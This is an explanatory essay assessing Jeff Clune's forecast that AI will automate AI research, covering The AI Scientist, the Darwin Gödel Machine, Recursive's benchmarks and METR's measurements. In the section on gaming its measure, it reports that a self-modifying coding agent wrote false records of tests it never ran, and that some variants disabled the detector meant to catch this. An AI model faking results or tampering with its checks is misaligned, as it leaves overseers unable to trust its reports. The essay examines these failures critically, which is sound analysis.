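# Jeff Clune on AI that automates AI research and science

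## What Clune claims and the reasoning behind it

Jeff Clune is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) who studies algorithms that continually generate new problems and solutions. Since 2019 he has argued that the fastest way to very capable AI is probably to build systems that learn to design it, rather than have people design it part by part. He now expects AI systems to take over AI research soon and to apply the same method to the other sciences, and he argues that safety work must take priority as this happens.

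The idea of machines that improve machines is much older. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at every such activity would therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI repeatedly improves AI, including its own ability to make further improvements. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the term.

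Clune earned two degrees in philosophy before a doctorate in computer science. According to his CV, he was a founding member of Uber AI Labs (2017–19), led a research team at OpenAI (2020–22), joined UBC in 2021 and advised DeepMind from 2023 to 2025. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company that intends to build self-improving AI. It launched that May with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Google's venture arm GV and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia took part, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, which added that the company had not yet published any concrete technical results. Clune therefore now has a financial stake in the forecast. His central argument predates the company by about seven years, so the stake can't explain how he came to it, but it is a reason to be more careful with his recent statements about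 timing than with his older ones.

### Three claims that travel together

Recursive says on its home page that it will start with AI that improves AI, and that the resulting "playbook" will soon let it transform every scientific discipline. It also says that self-improving AI is the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. Clune makes the same claims, and each needs its own support.

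Clune claims that AI can do AI research, which people can test today by building a system, giving it a research problem, and examining the results. His main evidence is The AI Scientist, which runs computational experiments and writes papers about them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

A system that can automate AI research would not automatically be able to automate other sciences. Most AI experiments are computer programs that finish in minutes or weeks and usually produce a number, and a machine can run thousands of them at once, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Clune said in 2023 that a model trained only on human data is unlikely to know a cure for cancer, since humans don't know one, and that such a model would have to become a scientist and learn which experiments to run. Even a system that was excellent at improving AI would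 still have to run slow experiments like the biologist's, or find a way around them.

The claim about superintelligence combines two claims, one about which route is fastest and one about how long it will take. The fastest route could still take decades. Clune has argued for the first claim at length but has said much less about timing.

### The argument of 2019

Clune (2019) makes the comparative case in *AI-GAs*, an essay he wrote at Uber. It begins with what he calls the manual approach, which he thought nearly the whole field was following. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as a better kind of memory or a better way of adjusting a network's connections, and someone later puts them all together. Clune lists more than fifty candidate blocks and asks how many are still missing. He thinks combining the blocks would be even harder than discovering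 them. A block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and nobody knows how to debug a machine made of hundreds of opaque parts. The work might also need an effort like the Apollo programme, but the profession rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), a system that learns how to produce general AI, by which he means AI about as smart as humans or smarter.

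Clune's argument begins with a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers tend to design a system by hand first, then use machine learning to tune the parts they designed, and finally, once there is enough data and computing power, let the machine learn the whole system. Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Programmers spent the early decades trying to write rules for seeing, with poor results. They then moved to a hybrid, in which people designed detectors for edges and textures (HOG and SIFT were two famous sets) and a learning algorithm worked out how best to use them. Starting around 2012, researchers found that a neural network could learn its own detectors from data. The learned systems performed better and also carried over to a wide range of visual tasks. By 2019 the same shift was starting in the design of machine learning systems themselves, since an automated search had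 found the network design that then held the record on ImageNet, a widely used image recognition test. Clune expects the pattern to continue until it covers everything that AI researchers now design.

Clune's next argument draws on Darwinian evolution, a very simple procedure that led from the first replicators to the human mind. He calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work" because it worked in evolution.

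If learning keeps replacing design, and a simple process can reach general intelligence, the remaining task is to work out what that process has to learn. Clune names three "pillars".

One thing Clune wants to automate is the design of a neural network's architecture, the way its parts connect. An outer search proposes many architectures and keeps those that learn well.

The learning algorithm itself can also be learned. A slow outer loop trains a network across many different tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Some methods search for starting values from which the network needs only a little ordinary training. Others train a network until its internal activity works as a learning procedure. Evolution similarly took an enormous amount of trial and error to produce brains that learn from few examples.

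The last pillar is the supply of training environments, meaning the problems an AI learns from and the order in which they arrive. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied of the three. He thinks the obvious approach, defining intelligence and rewarding whatever raises the score, would fail. There is no agreed definition, and even with one, the score would give no guidance for most of the process, just as IQ tests would be useless for breeding clever bacteria. The score could also mislead, because the steps that lead to a great invention often look nothing like it. The microwave oven came from work on radar, and a sponsor who paid only for faster ways to heat food would never have found it.

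Clune proposes an open-ended algorithm, a search process with no fixed end goal that keeps producing new and interesting results, each a possible starting point for others. He made an early attempt at one, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), with Rui Wang and other colleagues at Uber. POET pairs obstacle courses with simulated walking robots. It copies a course, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. It also tries robots from one course on another.

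Clune described one run of POET in a 2023 lecture at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*. A robot on flat ground had learned to move by dragging one knee, and it scored 298. On a course with small stumps, that gait made it trip, and it learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to flat ground, where it reached 349 with more training. When the researchers let the original robot keep training on flat ground without a time limit, it reached 309 and never stood. This is a single anecdote from a simplified simulation, but the control shows that practice on the harder course led to a better gait for flat ground than continued practice on flat ground did.

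An AI-GA differs slightly from recursive self-improvement, although the two now appear together. In the 2019 design, the outer loop can remain as unintelligent as evolution throughout. It produces better and better learners, but they don't have to help with the loop, as recursive self-improvement requires. Foundation models, large models trained on broad data such as text, made the combination practical, because a model that can write code and suggest experiments can replace blind variation. Recursive plans to combine the two by building AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms.

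### How far the inference goes

Historically, learned systems have overtaken hand-built ones only once there was enough computing power and data. That took decades in vision, and the trend doesn't show when it will happen in the next area. Clune conceded in 2019 that the computation an AI-GA needs did not yet exist, and he expected hand-built systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term.

Developments since 2019 only partly fit Clune's argument. Progress came faster than most people expected, which supports his argument, but it came largely from large language models, whose basic architecture people designed and which learned from text that people wrote. Clune responded by adding a fourth pillar, pre-training on human data, to speed up progress. That seems sensible, but it changes the argument. The 2019 plan was to bootstrap from almost nothing, as evolution had. Because evolution had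 no existing body of knowledge to learn from, it is a weaker precedent for the plan he now favours, and the case for that plan has to rest more on how well current systems perform.

Evolution is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence, but not that it can do so with limited computation, and Clune himself calls the amount that evolution on Earth required "unfathomable". It is also a single case, and anyone able to think about it necessarily lives on a planet where it worked, so we can infer little from Earth's success about how often such a process succeeds. Clune more or less grants this when he lists, among the things AI-GAs could teach, how likely intelligence is to emerge under the right conditions.

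At a public debate in 2019, another speaker asked Clune how he would manage without a planet-sized computer. He returned to the question in the MIT CBMM lecture, saying that computer scientists usually make progress by finding better abstractions. An AI-GA, he said, can concentrate on intelligence without reproducing everything evolution produced, such as the duck-billed platypus. His main answer was to use human data. His team at OpenAI had trained a network on about eight years' worth of YouTube videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so a second model guessed each action from the frames before and after it. After this training and some further trial and error, the network learned to make a diamond tool, which takes more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Without the videos, it learned almost nothing.

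That is good evidence that human data can remove much of the blind search. It is less clear that such data helps beyond the limits of human knowledge, where a machine scientist would have to work.

The method also has a gap, because an open-ended system needs some way to tell interesting new problems from pointless ones, and in 2019 Clune had no settled answer. His best suggestion was to reward an environment if experience in other environments helps an agent learn it faster, provided that the agent still has something to learn there. His later work has used foundation models in place of human judgement of what is interesting. In the 2023 lecture he still said that nobody had created a truly open-ended algorithm, and he asked his audience what was missing.

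Even so, the argument gives decent grounds to expect that machines will take over more and more of AI research from people, but not to predict a particular year.

### How near is "soon"?

Clune's statements about timing have changed a lot. In 2019 he wrote that he had "high uncertainty" about which path would reach general AI first, though he leaned towards AI-GAs. He thought a sudden runaway process was unlikely "any time soon" and expected to see signs of much progress beforehand.

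Two years later, Clune still described this as a possibility and gave no date. He told MIT Technology Review that an algorithm might start with little intelligence and bootstrap itself "all the way up potentially to AGI" (Heaven 2021, *Getting AI to create itself*, republished by UBC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for what Clune had called general AI. The remark in the same article that AGI "remains a fantasy" is Heaven's.

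On the TalkRL podcast in March 2023, Clune gave 2030 as his date for AGI, defined as AI doing half of the work that people were paid for in 2023. *Lessons from Jeff Clune*, a collection of his quotations, reproduces the statement. He said that AI would "probably" meet this definition around 2030, but in the same conversation he stood by a figure from the previous December, a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. These don't fit together well, because a 30% chance means AGI is more likely not to arrive by then. In the MIT CBMM lecture that year, he said there was "a long way to go", although the distance was getting shorter by the week.

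By January 2025, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jeff Clune* (2025), the conversation had moved from AGI in general to machines that do science. The first version of The AI Scientist had appeared in 2024, so Clune could describe automating research as an extension of a system that already ran.

Clune made his boldest statement in May 2026, the month Recursive launched, when he told IEEE Spectrum, "We are right around the corner." In the same article, *AI Is Starting to Build Better AI*, he said that the key pieces "work OK but not great". Both remarks can be true if the pieces are improving quickly, but the first depends on that improvement continuing.

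Clune's "soon" is not at all precise. In these statements, he gives a year and a probability only for AGI under an economic definition, and he did so more than three years ago. He gives neither for the automation of AI research, which is what he now forecasts, and Recursive doesn't date its own "soon" either. Anyone can check in 2030 whether AI does half of the paid work of 2023, but nobody can show in 2028 or 2031 that "right around the corner" was wrong. Real progress probably explains much of the shift in tone, since the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2019 could not. But the shift also coincides with Clune's move from adviser and academic to founder, and we can't separate the two influences from his statements alone.

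### What would be left for scientists

Clune is more specific about what automated research would look like than about when it will arrive. He imagines communities of AI agents that read one another's papers. An agent would run a study, write it up and "publish that paper to an internal archive", as *Lessons from Jeff Clune* quotes him from the Machine Learning Street Talk episode, and later studies would build on the papers in the archive. POET works the same way, with obstacle courses instead of papers. He thinks human science also works this way, with each new technology raising questions that nobody could have asked before. In automated research, agents would come up with the questions as well as answer them.

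In Clune's account, scientists gradually hand over more decisions to machines. They first become something like team leads, directing a group of agents much as a professor directs students. Later they set the research agenda and leave the projects to the machines, and eventually they only oversee the work. His 2019 essay describes a smaller version of this progression. He observed that when machines learn the learning algorithm, the researcher's job shifts from designing algorithms to designing environments, and he proposed that machines should generate the environments too.

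Clune does see a role for people. On TalkRL he said that humans are good at evaluating things they can't measure, and that researchers should use this judgement to decide whether an open-ended system is producing anything worthwhile. But judgement takes time, and Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, wants to automate the scientific method to break through what his co-founder Tim Rocktäschel calls an "information barrier", The Decoder reported. The idea comes from the novelist Stanisław Lem and refers to the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. If Recursive succeeds, the overseers at the end of Clune's progression will be responsible for more research than they can read, and will have to rely on other AI systems to summarise it.

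## What the systems he helped build have shown

Nobody has yet built the community of AI researchers that Clune describes, but he has helped build systems that do parts of its work. The most complete is The AI Scientist, which takes a broad topic and produces a finished paper.

### A program that writes papers

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes The AI Scientist, a program that calls existing language models in a planned order and passes the output of one step to the next. Clune is one of the senior authors, and most of the others work for or advise Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo.

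The system works in four phases. In the first, a person names an area of machine learning, and the system proposes research ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It keeps the ideas in an archive and uses them to generate more. It also searches a database of academic papers and drops any idea too close to published work.

An early version of The AI Scientist started from code that people had written and ran up to five planned experiments in order. The newer version writes its own code and explores many possible experiments as a branching tree, in which each node is one attempt. For each node, a language model writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if a plot is misleading or unlabelled.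 The system then extends several nodes at once. Sometimes it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a model chooses the most promising working experiment, and the system tries to improve on it.

This search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and testing which components matter. At the end of each stage, a model selects the best attempt, and the next stage starts from that attempt. In one run, the system tested whether an image classifier would rely less on misleading shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit, if it were slower to learn the features it normally learns fastest. The system began with coloured handwritten digits and later added photographs of faces and birds.

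In the third phase, the system writes the paper section by section from its notes and looks up literature to cite. In the fourth, a separate program called the Automated Reviewer grades the paper. The newer version usually takes from several hours to a little over 15 hours to produce a paper.

### Three papers at a workshop

To see how people would judge the system's papers, the researchers submitted three of them to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop invited work on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones.

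One of the papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance and, according to Sakana AI, higher than the scores of 55% of the human-written papers. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI paper that passed review. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

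The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three average submissions would have produced about two acceptances. But the sample is tiny, and three average papers would do as badly as the system's, or worse, about one time in five. The test shows that the system can write a passable workshop paper, but gives very little evidence of how often it would do so.

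People also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers by checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and did what the idea required, and that the formatting was correct. They didn't edit the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without any filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, among others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find them. Checking whether code implements an idea is a large part of what a research supervisor does, so the success rate of one in three applies to papers that had already passed some supervision.

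The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged one good enough for a workshop but none good enough for the main conference. Common faults in the system's work included naive ideas, code that implemented the main idea wrongly, and inaccurate citations.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The newer version, for example, used OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. Much stronger models are available now, so the results probably understate what this design could do today.

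The researchers have some evidence for expecting better papers. They ran The AI Scientist with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and newer models produced higher-scoring papers. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system could try more experiments for each paper. Even so, papers from the recent models only approached borderline quality for a workshop.

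Sakana AI calls the first of these trends a "clear scaling law". That is generous, because the term normally refers to a formula that links performance to an amount of computation or data, and this trend is a correlation with a date. It still matters for Clune's forecast, because if it holds, The AI Scientist will improve every time someone releases a better model, even if nobody changes the system's design. But the scores behind both trends came from the Automated Reviewer, so their reliability depends on how well it judges papers.

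### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

In the Automated Reviewer, a language model writes five separate reviews of a paper, following the guidelines of another leading conference, NeurIPS. The model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the five reviews into one decision.

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with the real ones at ICLR. On papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.66. This is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, so random guessing gets about 0.5. The figure for people is also 0.66, from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees and looked at how often they agreed.

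The averages match, but the errors behind them run in opposite directions. The Automated Reviewer's false positive rate, the share of rejected papers that it would have accepted, is 0.52, while the human rate is 0.17. If we treat the conference's decision as what a paper deserved, the rates work out like this:

| | Automated Reviewer accepts | Human reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 papers that deserve rejection | 52 | 17 |
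| Of 100 papers that deserve acceptance | 83 | 48 |

The Automated Reviewer does no better than chance on papers that deserve rejection. Human reviewers are much stricter, so they reject about half of the good papers.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of papers come from different conferences. The 52 also has a margin of error of about 10, though even 42 would be more than double the human figure.

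Leniency matters most when most of the papers are weak, which is likely when a machine can write them in bulk. Suppose an automated laboratory produced 100 papers and 10 of them were good. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, 8 of them good. Human reviewers would accept about 20, 5 of them good. Neither would filter the papers very well, but human reviewers would leave far fewer for someone else to sort through.

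Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers. F1 doesn't count correct rejections of bad papers, so it tends to favour lenient reviewers.

None of this refutes the finding that newer models write better papers, because a reviewer that accepts too many papers can still rank them in the right order. The larger worry is that the Automated Reviewer may give higher scores to polished prose. Newer models write more polished prose, so their scores could rise even if the science had not improved. The researchers tested the reviewer against decisions on conference papers, where good writing and good science probably go together more often than in a language model's output. A blind human ranking of papers from older and newer models would help settle this.

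### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Unlike the AI Scientist, which does research on other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code. Its name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which Clune was again a senior author, replaced proof with testing.

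The process starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own performance on coding problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which creates a new agent. The system first tests the new agent on 10 problems, and tests it on more only if it does well enough. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

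After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, up from 20% for the starting agent. That roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results others had reproduced, but fell short of the best closed systems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were much like those a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts and pick the best, and to take account of what it had already tried.

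The comparisons are more informative than the final scores. In one, the researchers had the starting agent make every modification, instead of letting improved agents make them. Progress came early and then tapered off. This is good evidence that better coding agents were also better at building their successors, which is the central idea of recursive self-improvement. In another comparison, the researchers removed the archive, so each change built on the latest working version. A bad change then made later progress harder. In the full system, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents. This is what we would expect from Clune's argument about stepping stones, and here it happened in software that does a practical job.

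The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools and procedures around the agent's language model, but the model itself stayed fixed, and its ability limited how far the agent could improve. The improvements also helped when the researchers switched to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%. A system that fully improved itself would also have to retrain its model, which Zhang and colleagues leave for later work. The rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive were also fixed.

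The method also assumes that an agent's coding score reflects how well it can improve itself. This is plausible, since changing one's own code is a programming task, but later work has found it only partly true. According to the survey of such systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for self-improvement when they built a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which means the agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants.

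### When the agent gamed its measure

Any system that optimises a score can raise it without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes cases of this in which the agent claimed to have tested its code when it had not. The agent wrote a false record of successful tests, later read that record, and concluded that its changes were sound, which looks more like self-deception than cheating.

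The researchers then tried to fix the problem through self-improvement. They scored the system on not inventing test results and told it to leave the detection mechanism alone. Many variants found real fixes, but some disabled the detection instead, and one of those earned a perfect score. The researchers caught this because the archive keeps every change along with the version it came from.

That record made the problem easy to find in a run of 80 rounds. It would be much harder to find in a system that made thousands of changes a day, because a person or another program has to read the record. Telling the system what not to do also wasn't enough, even in a small experiment where the researchers were looking for this kind of failure.

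### Letting the improver improve

Another fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is the human-written procedure for deciding what the agent should change next. This procedure suits programming, where doing the task and improving the agent require similar skills. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

Clune and colleagues, many of them at Meta, address this in a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which puts the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into a single program, all of which the system can edit. Its accuracy in predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71 on papers it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.63 for an existing reviewer that people had designed. It started at 0 only because the first version didn't answer in the required format.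 The system also learned to design better reward functions for training a simulated robot. In both areas it did about as well as a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand, without needing that adaptation itself. Its median scores were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The more interesting result is that agents evolved on paper review and robotics were far better than the starting agent at building agents to grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The starting agent made almost no progress. The benefit came almost entirely from the part of the evolved agents that makes improvements, which is evidence of a general skill at improving agents. The language model was still frozen, though, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown improvement that speeds itself up.

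### Recursive's records

Recursive published its first technical results in June 2026, a month after its launch. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company reported records on three benchmarks.

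The goal in NanoChat Autoresearch is to produce the best small language model that a single graphics chip (GPU) can train in five minutes. Models are scored in bits per byte, roughly how much information the model needs to encode each character of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The previous best, 0.9372, came from a public collaboration between dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents. Recursive's system reached 0.9109. Starting from a much cruder model, it still reached 0.9344, slightly better than the public record. Recursive notes that this may not be independent discovery, since the underlying models' training data may already have included many of the published techniques.

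The NanoGPT Speedrun measures how quickly a small language model can be trained to a set standard. The system lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. SOL-ExecBench covers 235 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chip. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware, closing 18% of the gap to that limit.

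The first two gains are each a little under 3%. They are more impressive than they sound, because many people had already worked on these records, but they are a long way from transforming AI research. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes tests of 18 models on a related speedrun, expresses doubt that methods from such contests carry over to training real models.

Recursive chose these tasks partly because they suit automation. A five-minute experiment can run almost 300 times a day on one chip, and each run produces a number that shows whether the idea helped. The results also vary little from run to run, so the system can tell a small improvement from noise and build on it. The AI Scientist has a much harder task because it may spend 15 hours on a paper and then rely on the verdict of a reviewer that can hardly identify weak papers.

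A system can also game a clear numerical score. Recursive says it checks every result for reward hacking and lucky variation before counting it as progress. It favoured benchmarks whose scoring it could harden against exploits. It also removed minor reward hacks from the previous best NanoChat solution and averaged that solution's results over 10 runs before comparing them with its own, which makes the comparison fairer. The company released material from its runs so that others can look for anything it missed.

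Recursive does not appear to have published any research results since then. In July the company agreed to a $410 million cloud computing deal, which Amazon announced in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. Recursive argued there that because AI is code and AI can code, closing the loop properly would make it possible to automate the scientific method.

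### Better scores and better questions

That argument leaves out the step of deciding which problem deserves the effort, which scientists often have to do before anyone knows how to measure success. On each of Recursive's benchmarks, people had decided what to improve and how to measure it before the system began. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had its goal from the start, although its archive gave it freedom in how to get there.

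Clune's 2019 warning about fixed scores applies here. An engineer rewarded only for a better five-minute training run would have little reason to ask whether models should learn in an entirely different way.

The AI Scientist is the only one of these systems that chooses its own questions, though people pick the area. In its earlier version, a language model rated each new idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Weak ideas were still among its most common failures. Lu and colleagues say it is unclear how far AI can produce the great conceptual leaps of science.

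Still, much of ordinary AI research consists of improving a known metric. Faster training and more efficient chips make other experiments cheaper, including experiments on questions that people choose. Systems like Recursive's could therefore speed up the field considerably before any machine is good at deciding what to study.

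## How outside measurements and critics bear on the forecast

Clune's systems run mostly on language models that other companies train. If AI is starting to take over AI research, the clearest signs should appear inside those companies, which have stronger models and far more computing power for testing ideas than the public does.

### Inside Anthropic

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began an investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

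Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

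The estimate depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

For Clune's forecast, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a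 job offer from the company. METR's assessment is much better evidence than a company's word about itself, but accepting it still requires a lot of trust in METR's judgement.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her simple model, a system's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two contributed equally to past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

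Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally. If the supply of experiments is fixed, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

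The square root is an assumption, and people often judge their own productivity poorly. But if Cotra is roughly right, AI is already supplying a great deal of research labour, as Clune expects. Her calculation also implies that ten times the labour has only doubled progress, because somebody still has to run the experiments.

Anthropic has also tried to measure directly how much of the work its models do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

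*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), explains how Anthropic produced the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

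So Claude both gathered the evidence about Claude's work and graded it. The estimate would be much more convincing if people who didn't know Claude's grades also graded a sample. The steep rise since February could reflect only a modest improvement in the models, if many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading and crossed it at once.

METR's findings fit this picture fairly well. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was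 low.

### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much sooner. To estimate the horizon, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and looks at how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

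In the *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months. That pace now looks too slow, because in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models. Reaching 27 hours in those 20 months requires a doubling every 4.2 months on average.

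However, the two measurements come from different sets of tasks. METR had added much longer tasks by November, so some of the gap between 7 and 27 may reflect the change in tasks.

Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend are solid. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early doublings were therefore easy. Progress since March 2025 has been above that range, so this criticism explains little of it.

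The other reanalysis looks at the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for people's failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

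Clune's forecast depends more on the trend than on the exact level, so the trend's robustness supports it. But the horizon describes tasks whose answers a program can check. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both areas, and automatic checking makes both well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

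### Research without an answer key

METR's November update also tested this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its researchers found none of them useful. In another test, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

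Designing an evaluation is ordinary AI research, and METR's staff know what a good one looks like, so this is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI research is nearly automated. It also fits with The AI Scientist, whose ideas were often naive. In a July 2026 preprint, researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions reported a similar weakness in agents with a $3,000 budget, which did poorly at open-ended research.

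An experiment inside Anthropic produced a more encouraging result. It compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to choose the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test as picking a better step than the researcher, but it describes the score as matching the researcher's judgement, which is a different achievement. Either way, choosing the next step in a project somebody else has started is easier than deciding which project to start.

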